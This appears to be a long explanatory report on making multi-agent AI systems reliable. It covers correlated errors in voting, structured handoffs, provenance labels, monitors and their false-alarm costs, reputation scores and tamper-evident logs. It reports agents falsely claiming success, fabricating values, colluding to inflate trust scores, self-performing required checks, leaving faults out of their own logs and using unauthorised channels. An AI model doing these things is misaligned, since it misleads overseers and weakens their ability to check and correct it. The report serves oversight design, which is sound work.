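Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability ε. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two agents err or when all three do:

P(wrong majority) = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

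With ε = 0.1, the result is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%, well below the 10% error rate of a single agent. If the agents always err together, the vote is still wrong in 10% of cases, and the company pays for two extra agents without reducing errors.

Real agents are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that on a share ρ of questions the three agents in effect share a single draw, so that they are all right or all wrong, and otherwise they err independently. Then:

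P(wrong majority) = ρε + (1 − ρ)[3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³]

If the agents share a draw half the time, the figure is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%. Adding agents reduces only the second term. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical analysis of when several agents outperform one, calls the first term, ρε, the common-shock floor.

| How the agents err | One agent | Three agents | Five agents | Very many agents |
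|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | Close to 0% |
| From a shared draw half the time | 10% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 5% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. Reid and colleagues report from this research that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On one of the test sets, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design shared errors more often, as did more accurate models. A company that buys the best model from each supplier may therefore get less independence than it hopes for.

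*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models presumably account for some of this gap. But if 15 models were each right only 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on about 98% of questions. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the legal questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

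Running the same model several times helps even less. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from one model. A standard formula converts N voters with pairwise correlation ρ into an effective number of independent voters:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.53, three copies count as about one and a half independent voters, and adding more copies never brings the total to two. *Odds Law* (2026), another mathematical analysis, points out that even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as only about ten.

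The formula measures how steady the vote is, not how accurate it is. Copies of a model that all answer easy questions correctly and all fail on hard ones are also highly correlated. *Odds Law* shows that a large enough majority still reaches the right answer if the shared influences leave each voter more likely to be right than wrong. If they push each voter's chance of being right below half, extra voters make the wrong answer more likely.

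Voting works when models make different mistakes. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read chemical hazard statements from images of an official database, ten times for each of nine substances. On substances with several statements, the strongest model never failed, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 runs and the weakest in 30 of 70. A majority vote over individual statements corrected 36 of these 37 failures. The remaining failure happened when a server error removed one model's answer, so the other two had to agree, and one of them had missed a statement.

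The vote was therefore much better than the weakest model, but no better than the strongest. Nine substances are also too few to establish how often the models' errors would coincide. Tunctürk and colleagues also point out that adding agents cannot compensate for a fault in the voting software. They calculate that if the software failed on 5% of jobs, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

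For the login page, three research agents would help only if they could go wrong in different ways. If they all read the same misleading web page, they may all return 1,000, even if they come from different vendors. The company would do better to give them different sources and to ask a person when the agents disagree.

### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Computer scientists studied groups with faulty members long before language models existed. The best-known result comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In the problem, several generals surround a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat. Some of them may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues.

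The problem reduces to one commander who sends an order to the others, called lieutenants. In any solution, all loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

With unsigned messages, three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same order if one may be a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant says he received "retreat". Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the loyal lieutenant can't tell which. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals. They also gave a method that works with that number, in which the lieutenants repeatedly tell one another what they have heard and go with the majority. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can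 forge or alter them, this minimum no longer applies, because a commander who signs two conflicting orders leaves proof of treachery.

A faulty research agent might tell the coding agent that the limit is 1,000 and the review agent that it is 10. An agreement protocol would ensure that all the properly functioning agents settled on the same value, so the page and its tests would use the same limit.

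But in the case of the login page, the research agent gave everyone the same number, 1,000. Under the protocol's definition, it behaved like a loyal commander, so the second condition would require every other agent to adopt that number. The protocol cannot check a value against the outside world. Lamport, Shostak and Pease recognised this limit when they discussed computer systems. If an input device is faulty, their method guarantees only that all the processors use the same input, so an important input needs several separate devices.

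The proof also holds only if the number of faulty members stays within a limit. A company can estimate how many of its machines are likely to break at once, because hardware faults are often independent. It has much less reason to assume that at most one of four language models will misunderstand the same question.

### Forms instead of free text

One way to stop a guess from passing as a fact is to change what agents are allowed to hand over. In a structured handoff, an agent fills in a fixed set of fields instead of writing a paragraph. For the login limit, the fields might look like this:

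```json
{
  "setting": "login_attempt_limit",
  "value": 1000,
  "source": null,
  "supporting_passage": null,
  "status": "unverified"
}
```

The empty `source` field shows that the research agent gave no source for the figure, which was easy to miss in the sentence about "current guidance". Ordinary software can block the entry from being saved until the agent supplies a source or a person accepts the figure without one.

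Reid and colleagues illustrate the benefit of using a form with the example of a travel assistant. A contractor asks for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the assistant sends a booking agent a summary that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Neither agent has misreported the request. If the assistant had sent a form, the booking agent would have seen the two empty fields and asked for the missing details.

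A form can also protect the original request. In ten of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task at the start, so the agents that produced the answer never received the real question. If every handoff includes the user's own words in a field that agents can't edit, later agents can at least compare their instructions with the request.

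Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical measures for systems under one organisation's control. But a structured form mainly catches missing or badly formatted information, so a wrong number such as 1,000 can pass. A required field may also encourage an agent to invent a value. In some of the failed runs, agents passed tools placeholders such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", and the tools reported success. Forms should therefore let an agent answer "unknown", and the receiving software should treat that answer as a normal result instead of an error.

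Fixed fields can also exclude an important detail. For example, the page that recommended 1,000 might have been about a test system with no real customers. A research agent writing freely might have mentioned this, but it couldn't do so in a form with no place for it. A short notes field solves the problem only if the next agent takes the notes into account.

### Labels that record where a fact came from

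A provenance label stays with a piece of information and records who created it, when, and on what evidence. In the AI Village, a label on the contact list would have shown that Sonnet had created the list without a source. Reid and colleagues recommend separating generated from verified material and instructing agents to give the verified material more weight.

Provenance was the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 failed runs, more than any other type of control that Wang and colleagues considered. Most of these runs involved fabrications, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have blocked. Provenance labels could have helped in 36 runs altogether. They probably wouldn't have helped in the other 59, often because an agent had sound information but made a poor decision. An independent review of the evidence could have helped in 70 runs. These figures are judgements about what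 might have worked, since the researchers did not rerun the jobs with the controls in place.

The label is also only as reliable as whatever writes it. If the research agent writes its own label, it can cite a page it never opened. The software that fetches web pages should therefore record the address and save a copy, so that the label is based on a record the language model can't make up. This record proves that the agent opened the page, but not that the page supports the figure of 1,000 or that the page is right. Showing the supporting passage to the next agent makes a misreading easier to catch.

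Labels also tend to disappear when agents copy or summarise information. The coding agent may copy the number into a program without its label, or combine six facts, one of them unverified, into a paragraph that looks equally reliable throughout. To prevent this, the company's software has to attach the labels of the inputs to whatever an agent produces from them. But after a few steps nearly everything may count as unverified, a problem that information-flow control also has with material from the web.

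Labels are more useful when each one points to the specific entries that a claim came from. An agent that finds 1,000 in the settings, the code, the tests and the documentation could then follow the links back and count them as one source. The links would also help with repairs. Restoring an agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, a task description or a rule about when to stop, and the restored agent would have repeated it. If someone changes the limit back to 10, the links show which programs, documents and agent memories still depend on 1,000.

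## Checking agents while they work

Marking the figure of 1,000 as unverified helps only if a person or program then checks it. The company could check it when the research agent saves it, when the review agent reads the code, or just before the deployment agent ships the page. It could also watch how its agents normally behave and investigate anything unusual.

### What different checks can catch

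| Check | Information available | Timing | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The details of one action, such as an amount or recipient | Before the action | A wrong value that the rule allows |
| Comparison with an outside source | The agent's output and independent evidence, such as a database record | After the output, ideally before anyone uses it | Anything the source omits or gets wrong |
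| Review by another model | Whatever the company shows the reviewer | Between steps or at the end of a job | Errors the reviewer would also make, or has no evidence of |
| Anomaly detection | Patterns over many actions or agents | Once enough unusual activity has built up | A fault that looks like normal work |
| Human approval | A summary, or the full record if there is time | Before the action, often after a wait | Errors a hurried reader overlooks |

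A rule capping the login limit at 20 would have blocked the value of 1,000. The coding agent's own test didn't block it because the test took its expected number from the settings file rather than an outside source. Comparing the value with a published security guideline would have been a real test. Anomaly detection would probably have missed the entry, since the research agent ordinarily saves numbers to that file.

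Anomaly detection works better when one monitor covers all the agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example in which a group of support agents escalates more cases than usual. The rise is 1.3 standard deviations, below the alarm threshold of 2.0. If two other groups showed the same rise that week, none of three separate monitors would raise an alarm. But if the groups normally vary independently, their combined score is 3 × 1.3 / √3 = 2.25, which is enough for an alarm. The cause may still be harmless, such as a busy week for everyone.

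It also matters who performs the check. In TrustFork, requiring a check before each change gave mixed results, partly because the risky agent could satisfy the rule by performing the check itself.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an action is faulty, d the share of faults the check catches, L the loss from a fault that gets through, and c the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile on average if:

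p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of the research agent's entries are wrong, and a reviewer who costs $20 per entry catches 80% of the errors. If a wrong entry costs the company $5,000, each review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80, but if a wrong entry costs $500, it saves only $8. Reviewing breaks even when a wrong entry costs $1,250. It is therefore probably worth reviewing an entry about a login limit, but not one about the colour of a button.

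L is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate because it includes damage to later work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Each request started a new conversation, and the agent had to build on its earlier code. The agents completed 95% of requests on average when they received them one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Requests that started from code with an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code. An early mistake therefore has a higher L than the same mistake in the last step of a job.

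The condition also holds only if catching a fault prevents the loss. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that their work had failed verification and gave them one chance to fix it, the agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. When they also named the failing test, the agents fixed between a quarter and a half. If the research agent fixed a third of the errors the reviewer caught, and the rest went into service, the average saving would fall from $80 to about $27. The company can avoid this by holding the entry until it is right, or by revoking the agent's permissions if the check exposes a wider fault, but it then bears the cost of the delay.

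False alarms add to the cost as well. If a check wrongly flags a share f of sound actions, and each false alarm costs w to resolve, the full cost per action is:

c + (1 − p) × f × w

With a false-alarm rate of 17% and $100 of work wasted per false alarm, the average cost of a $20 review rises to about $37. The review would still be worth its cost when the potential loss is $5,000, but the break-even loss would rise from $1,250 to about $2,300.

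### Checking a random sample

Instead of reviewing every action, the company could review a random share s of them. If a fault occurs n times, the chance of missing it every time is:

(1 − s × d)ⁿ

If the company checks 10% of actions and catches 80% of the faults in those it checks, each faulty action has an 8% chance of being caught. The company would then have a 92% chance of missing a fault that occurs once, and a 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%, chance of missing every occurrence of a fault that occurs 50 times.

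Sampling reduces the average cost of review from $20 to $2 per action, and it suits faults that recur, such as a research agent that misreads every table of a certain kind. But on average, the first faulty action the company caught would be the twelfth or thirteenth, and the earlier ones would already have taken effect. An agent that takes 2 actions a minute reaches that point in about six minutes. The login limit was a single entry, so sampling would very probably have missed it.

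The formula holds only if the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of noticing the fault each time they check it. If the reviewer instead always notices 80% of the *kinds* of fault and never notices the other 20%, the chance of missing a fault that occurs 50 times is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 20%. Checking every action would still leave it at 20%, and only a different kind of check would reduce it.

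A sensible policy is to check every action that could do serious damage by itself, and a random sample of routine work. For the software team, that would mean checking every deployment, every change to a security setting, and a random tenth of everything else.

### Turning conduct into a score

An agent's past conduct can help the company decide how closely to check it. In *The Beta Reputation System* (2002), Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a simple way to turn a record into a score. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of good conduct as equally likely. After g good outcomes and b bad ones, the estimated probability that the next outcome will be good is:

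(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

An agent with 98 good outcomes in 100 scores 99/102, or about 0.97, so its estimated fault probability is 3/102. Using that as p in the cost condition, the $20 review is worth its cost when the potential loss exceeds $850. If the agent reaches 998 good outcomes in 1,000, the break-even loss rises to $8,350, so the company can reasonably stop reviewing many of the agent's smaller jobs.

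A high score is much weaker evidence about a rare action with high stakes. The 100 outcomes may all be small edits to settings, which show little about how the agent would handle deleting a customer database. The score also counts every bad outcome equally, so a typing error lowers it as much as a data breach. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) excludes safety from its overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look good on average.

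Even a perfect record leaves room for rare faults. If an agent has had n independent outcomes and no failures, then at 95% confidence its true fault rate could be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 clean outcomes, this bound is about 3%. The company would need about 30,000 clean outcomes under the same conditions to show, with the same confidence, that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 actions. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) uses a bound of the same form for a different question, whether an agent is running its declared model. A checker reruns recorded requests on that model and looks for differences. If the agent passes n of these checks, the bound limits how far it could still depart from the declared model.

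Jøsang and Ismail give ratings less weight as they age, which suits an agent that changes gradually. But when the company replaces the agent's model, the change takes effect at once, while the old model's ratings still make up most of the score. The company should therefore start a new record, and do the same after a major change to the agent's instructions or tools. Zhou's proposed certificates contain a fingerprint of the agent's tool set, and adding a tool blocks access until a person or organisation authorises the agent again. The company could reset the score at the same point.

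The formula gives a new identity with no record a score of 1/2. An agent with 20 good outcomes and 80 bad ones scores about 0.21, so its owner could more than double the score by registering it again under a new name. Inside the company, the identity register should prevent this. For outside agents, the company should look at the number of outcomes as well as the score, and start newcomers on small jobs whose results it can check.

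### Combining ratings from several agents

One agent may have too little experience of another to judge it, so a network can pool ratings. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina (2003) designed for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from members that others trust. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the agents that have served it well. If C is the table of these shares and t is the list of overall scores, then:

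t = Cᵀt

An agent's score is the sum of the trust it receives from the others, weighted by their own scores. A computer can find these by starting with equal scores and repeating the calculation until they stop changing.

Two agents that rate only each other can exploit this, because any trust that reaches them never leaves. Suppose every other agent gives the pair just 2% of its trust. With each repetition more trust flows in, until the pair holds all of it. EigenTrust counters this by always returning a fixed share of the trust, a, to members that the operator has chosen in advance, listed in v:

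t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + av

If a is 20% and neither of the colluding agents is on the list, the pair ends up with about 7% of the trust. That is still more than the 2% it received from the others. The defence also depends on choosing reliable members for the list.

Collusion distorts a simple beta score even more easily. An agent with 8 good outcomes in 20 scores 0.41. If a partner adds 80 favourable ratings, the score rises to 0.87. Raters can also inflate scores without colluding, since copies of one model may make the same mistakes and therefore approve each other's work.

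A company that runs all its own agents can largely avoid the problem by counting outcomes it has verified, such as entries that a person later confirmed or corrected, and ignoring the agents' opinions of one another. Pooled ratings are more useful between organisations, where no one can see all the outcomes. It helps to limit how much weight any one owner's agents have in those ratings.

### How well monitors perform

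In recent tests, automated monitors differed widely in how many failures they caught and how often they raised false alarms. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared several lightweight monitors on agents that used real tools. One check recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the results its tools had returned, and caught 60% of failures without flagging any of 63 sound runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. An anomaly monitor trained only on healthy runs caught 54% and wrongly flagged 17%.

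*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that follow a team of agents step by step. After each step, the reviewer must let the run continue or raise an alarm, without seeing later steps. The researchers trained a small model to do this and compared it with larger general-purpose models.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Sound runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dubey: comparison with tool results | 60% | 0 of 63 |
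| Dubey: anomaly monitor | 54% | 17% |
| Dubey: review by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues: small trained reviewer | 59.5%, at the exact step | 2.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0%, at the exact step | 43.2% |

The two studies used different tasks and counted success differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Dubey worked mostly with small models on tasks whose answers software could recalculate. Zhang and colleagues took their test runs from the same collection as the training runs, which favours their reviewer. On a separate benchmark, the reviewer still found the exact faulty step in 57.7% of failed runs, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1, but that benchmark contains no sound runs, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate.

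A monitor that reviews every step has many chances to make a mistake. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of steps, independently each time, it will interrupt about 39% of 50-step runs in which the agent does nothing wrong.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 runs contain a fault. A reviewer with Gemini's rates would catch 11 of the 20 faulty runs and wrongly flag about 50 sound ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false. At DeepSeek's false-alarm rate, people would have to check more than 420 false alarms.

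Fixed rules can have the same problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites research in which formal rule monitors caught most attacks but raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that withheld an answer if it contained a number the agent had never seen in its material. Of the 62 answers it withheld, 24% were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, so withholding answers at random would have worked better. This was partly because the rule counted list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. Dubey's successful check used a similar idea, which suggests that the details of a rule matter a great deal.

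Anomaly monitors also need to be calibrated to each system's normal behavior. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents built on one model and applied it to agents built on another, it did little better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. It worked again after recalibration on the new model. The monitor caught only 4.8% of failures in runs collected by Zhang and colleagues, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the error, which left little unusual activity to detect.

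On another collection, Dubey's monitor caught 51% of cases in which an agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of cases involving inaccurate information. Such a monitor might flag the research agent trying to deploy software but would probably miss a wrong number in the settings file.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Models make many of the same errors, so having a second model review the first one's work is not an independent check. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

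The way an agent reports its work can also mislead a reviewer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied cases in which an agent claims success although the job has failed, such as an airline agent that announces a refund when the database has no record of one. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acted as reviewers and tried to tell these cases from real successes. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. None exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. The models tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the job was done. They are no longer the most capable models, so current ones may do better.

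False claims made up a much smaller share of failures where someone else could check the result. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, compared with 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. The tasks differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the customer's check caused the difference.

Giving a reviewer better evidence can help more than choosing a better reviewer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a model judged an answer that another system had written from three retrieved passages. The model flagged the answer's error once it could see the passages too. In the login case, the review agent had the code and the settings file but not the web page that the 1,000 came from, so even a very capable reviewer would have had to rely on its own knowledge of login limits.

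The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the error. Wang and colleagues found 44 failed runs in which a check had approved something wrong. In 16, an agent had made something up, so the reviewer needed the source. In 6, a handoff had corrupted the task, so the reviewer needed the user's original request. Another 16 began with a wrong decision, which a reviewer may repeat if it works from the same inputs.

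A second review by the same model can find defects that the first missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that when the same model did two reviews, 52.2% of the defects it found appeared in both. Neither review will catch defects that the model never recognises.

In the cost condition, d should therefore be the share of the agents' *own* errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose the review agent catches 80% of the mistakes that engineers plant in the code, but only 40% of the coding agent's own. The expected saving from checking the coding agent's work is then half of what we would calculate from the planted mistakes.

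### More approvals than people can read

Human reviewers have different blind spots from models, but they work far more slowly. Five agents that each take 2 actions a minute produce 600 actions an hour. A reviewer who can check 12 actions an hour could cover only 2% of them.

Under this kind of load, reviewers start to approve actions mechanically. According to Reid and colleagues, they also stop forming their own view of the task, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. The company may not notice any of this, because the queue keeps moving and every action still has a person's approval in the log.

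If overload cuts a reviewer's detection rate from 80% to 20%, the average saving from reviewing a $5,000 risk falls from $80 to $20, which only just covers the cost of the review.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. To catch trouble early, it can track how long reviewers spend on each request and how often they overrule an agent.

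A more direct test is to put known errors into the approval queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the result with what people catch when they have enough time, because the difference shows how much workload affects the catch rate. The company needs to plant enough errors to estimate the rate well. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

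Leaving low-risk actions to automatic rules gives reviewers more time for deployments and security settings. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people, so that they stay engaged and keep their skills.

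## Keeping records that can be relied on afterwards

Some faults will get past every check, and the company then has to use its records to work out what happened. Its log entry for the login limit shows that the research agent, with a verified identity and permission to write, saved the value 1,000 at 14:02. An investigator would also want to know who asked for the work, what the agent had read, and whether anyone could have changed the log entry since.

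### What one record should contain

Besanson proposes a record with six fields for every action. The table fills them in for the login limit and adds two rows at the end, for the value saved and the agent's inputs.

| Field | Entry for the login limit |
|---|---|
| Call chain | Dana → intake-agent/run-1907 → research-agent/run-4821 |
| Planner | research-agent/run-4821 |
| Executor | research-agent/run-4821 |
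| Tool | File store, write to the login settings file |
| Authority | Change login settings |
| Rules evaluated | Token valid: yes. Permission to write: yes |
| Value saved | 1,000 |
| Inputs | Task from the intake agent, standing instructions (version 7), copy of the web page opened at 13:59 |

The planner is the agent that chose the action, and the executor is the agent that called the tool. The research agent did both for the login limit. When the page is released, the intake agent makes the decision and the deployment agent calls the deployment tool, so an investigator who knew only the executor would start with the wrong agent.

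The authority field holds the permissions that everyone in the chain shared at that moment, though someone may have changed them since. The list of rules shows that no rule limited the size of the number.

Inputs are the most useful records for telling the possible causes apart. Without a copy of the web page, the company can't distinguish a planted instruction from a misread table. Besanson's wider trace covers both the agent's state and its action. For a language model, the state should include all the text it received. Surapani and colleagues also recommend recording what each tool returned, because it affects later decisions, and linking each action to the information that led to it. These links take more resources to record and search than any other part of a log.

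Proposed standards can require much less. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines an IETF working-group draft on agent authorisation that sets seven minimum audit fields. These include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum could show that the research agent changed the login settings, but not what the new limit was.

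When several agents work on a job, their records should form a tree, with each worker's records attached to the orchestrator's decision to assign the work. Besanson warns against letting an orchestrator replace the workers' records with a summary. If the intake agent kept only the line "login limit set", nobody could tell from the log which agent had chosen the limit.

### A log with three entries

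A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called a hash, which works like a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ k ‖ cₖ)

Here H is the hash function, k is the entry's number, cₖ is its content, and ‖ joins the parts together. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed authorisation system for agents, builds its audit log this way.

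Suppose the company's log has three entries. The four-character hashes below are invented. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:58, intake agent assigns the research | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02, research agent saves 1,000 | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 14:20, coding agent reads the settings file | b940 | 2fd8 |

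Someone later changes 1,000 to 10 in entry 2. An auditor recalculates the hash of that entry and gets e3a7, but the log shows b940, so the auditor knows that the entry has changed.

A more careful culprit would also replace b940 with e3a7 in entry 2. The auditor could still detect the change, because entry 3 lists b940 as the previous hash. Correcting that alters entry 3, so the culprit would also have to change its hash from 2fd8 to, say, 51bc. The whole chain would then be consistent again, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

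A hash chain can't expose someone who can rewrite all of it unless another party holds a copy of the latest hash. The logging service can sign the statement "entry 3, hash 2fd8" with its private key and send it to an outside auditor. If the log later shows 51bc for entry 3, the auditor can prove that the log has changed, and the signature prevents the logging service from denying that it sent 2fd8.

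The outside copy also exposes deletions from the end of the log. Without it, removing entry 3 would leave a valid chain of two entries. Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries added since the last copy, so sending copies more often leaves fewer entries open to tampering.

### Unaltered, complete and true

Hashes and signatures can show that a log hasn't been altered, but they are less useful for showing that it is complete, and they can't show that its entries are true.

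If log entries are numbered consecutively, a missing entry in the middle leaves a gap in the numbering. If the recipient of every message also signs a receipt for it, neither side can later omit the message without contradicting the other side's copy. But an entry that nobody wrote leaves no gap. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including agents communicating through unauthorised channels and logs capturing only some of their messages.

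Zhao therefore tests completeness separately, by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write. If the file store's own record contains a change that the agent's log lacks, the log is incomplete, even if its hash chain is intact.

A validly signed entry can still be false. If the research agent records that 1,000 comes from "current guidance", the signature shows which agent made the claim and that nobody has edited it, but the auditor still has to check the guidance. The auditor also has to check the rules in the log, because, as Besanson points out, a system can produce clean records while it follows a rule that misinterprets the law.

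According to Surapani and colleagues, a signature can prove that the holder of a key approved something, but not that the person understood and intended the particular effect. Dana approved a new login page but never saw the limit, so a signature on her request wouldn't show that she intended it. More cryptography can't solve this problem, so a person has to confirm the important details, such as security settings, before they take effect.

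### Who should write the log

An agent that writes its own log can leave out its faults. The company should therefore get its main record from the software that carries out the agent's actions, such as the file store or the deployment tool. This software should run on a different machine from the agent, so that an intruder who takes over the agent can't rewrite the log.

Zhao uses an invented firm to show how separate records work together. The firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent keeps a log, the authorisation server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries. Zhao first makes the claim precise enough to check. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March must have a prior approval that names the recipient and the attachment.

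For one email, all three records agree on the recipient, the attachment and the approval, so the agent followed the policy. For a second email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the gateway shows that the email went out, but the authorisation server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. For a third email, the server's records for that hour are lost, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it.

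Proving the claim is much harder than disproving it, because the firm has to show that its records cover every email. It can do this only if every outgoing email has to pass through the gateway. Similarly, the file store's log can cover every change to the software team's settings file only if agents have no other way to change the file. The log would miss any edits the coding agent made directly on the disk.

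The company's engineers may be happy to rely on the file store's log, but a customer whose account the intruder opened might not, because the company runs the file store and has an interest in the outcome. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* makes the same point about any log that an organisation runs for itself. Sending hashes to an outside auditor would reassure the customer that the company hasn't edited the log since the break-in, but not that it recorded everything.

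### Machines that check one another's logs

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for computers that work together but belong to organisations that may not trust one another. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. With every message, it sends a signed copy of its latest hash, which commits it to everything in its log up to that point. The recipient logs the message and returns a signed hash of its own.

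Several other nodes act as witnesses for each node. They collect the signed hashes it has given to others and request the matching log entries from it. If a dishonest node kept two logs and showed them to different partners, no single chain could contain the hashes from both, so the witnesses would have signed proof of the deception.

The witnesses then check the node's behaviour by giving the inputs from the log to a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the program the node should be running. If its outputs differ from those in the log, the node is faulty, and the witnesses can prove this to everyone else.

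Haeberlen and colleagues distinguish between exposing a node, which requires proof, and suspecting it because it hasn't answered. Their system offers two guarantees:

- **Completeness.** If a node breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually expose or permanently suspect a faulty node involved. This may be an accomplice that passed on the effects of the fault. Correct nodes will also permanently suspect any node that never acknowledges a message from one of them.
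- **Accuracy.** No correct node ever exposes another correct node, or suspects it forever. A slow but honest node can clear itself by answering.

These guarantees assume that a correct node always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and that messages between correct nodes eventually arrive. They also assume that nobody can break the hash function or forge a correct node's signature, and that each node has a single identity. The witnesses must have the reference implementation, and for every node, either the node itself or at least one of its witnesses must be correct.

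The last assumption determines how many witnesses each node needs. If up to 10 of 100 nodes may be faulty, the full guarantee requires 10 witnesses per node. The number falls if the operator accepts a small probability P that some node has only faulty witnesses. For N nodes, of which a share φ may be faulty, each node then needs

ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ

witnesses. With N = 100, φ = 0.1 and P = 1%, the answer is 4. This matters in large networks, because under the full guarantee the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the system to a few hundred.

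Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds faults only after they have affected a correct node, so it isn't enough on its own when a fault could do irreversible damage. They also note that it can't verify information from outside the network. If a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, the witnesses would need another station or a satellite image to detect the error.

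### Rerunning a language model

Replay works well for the ordinary software around the agents. The file store's permission check returns the same result whenever it has the same token and rules, so an auditor can rerun it. Besanson built a checker that compares recorded actions with the declared rules, and it found no discrepancies in 50 simulated runs. This result is modest because Besanson designed both the system and the checker.

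PeerReview needs identical outputs from identical inputs, which language models often don't produce. A model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't fully solve this. Zhou ran nine models, mostly from 2025, ten times on each of 100 prompts at that setting, and measured how often two answers had the same character in the same position. The average was 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 61.7% for GPT-4.1 and 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. The measure exaggerates the differences between answers, because one extra word near the start shifts everything after it, but most of these models still fall far short of identical outputs.

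A rerun is still useful in Zhou's check for a swapped model. Repeated answers from the same model matched in 53.8% of positions on average, compared with 11.4% for answers from different providers' models.

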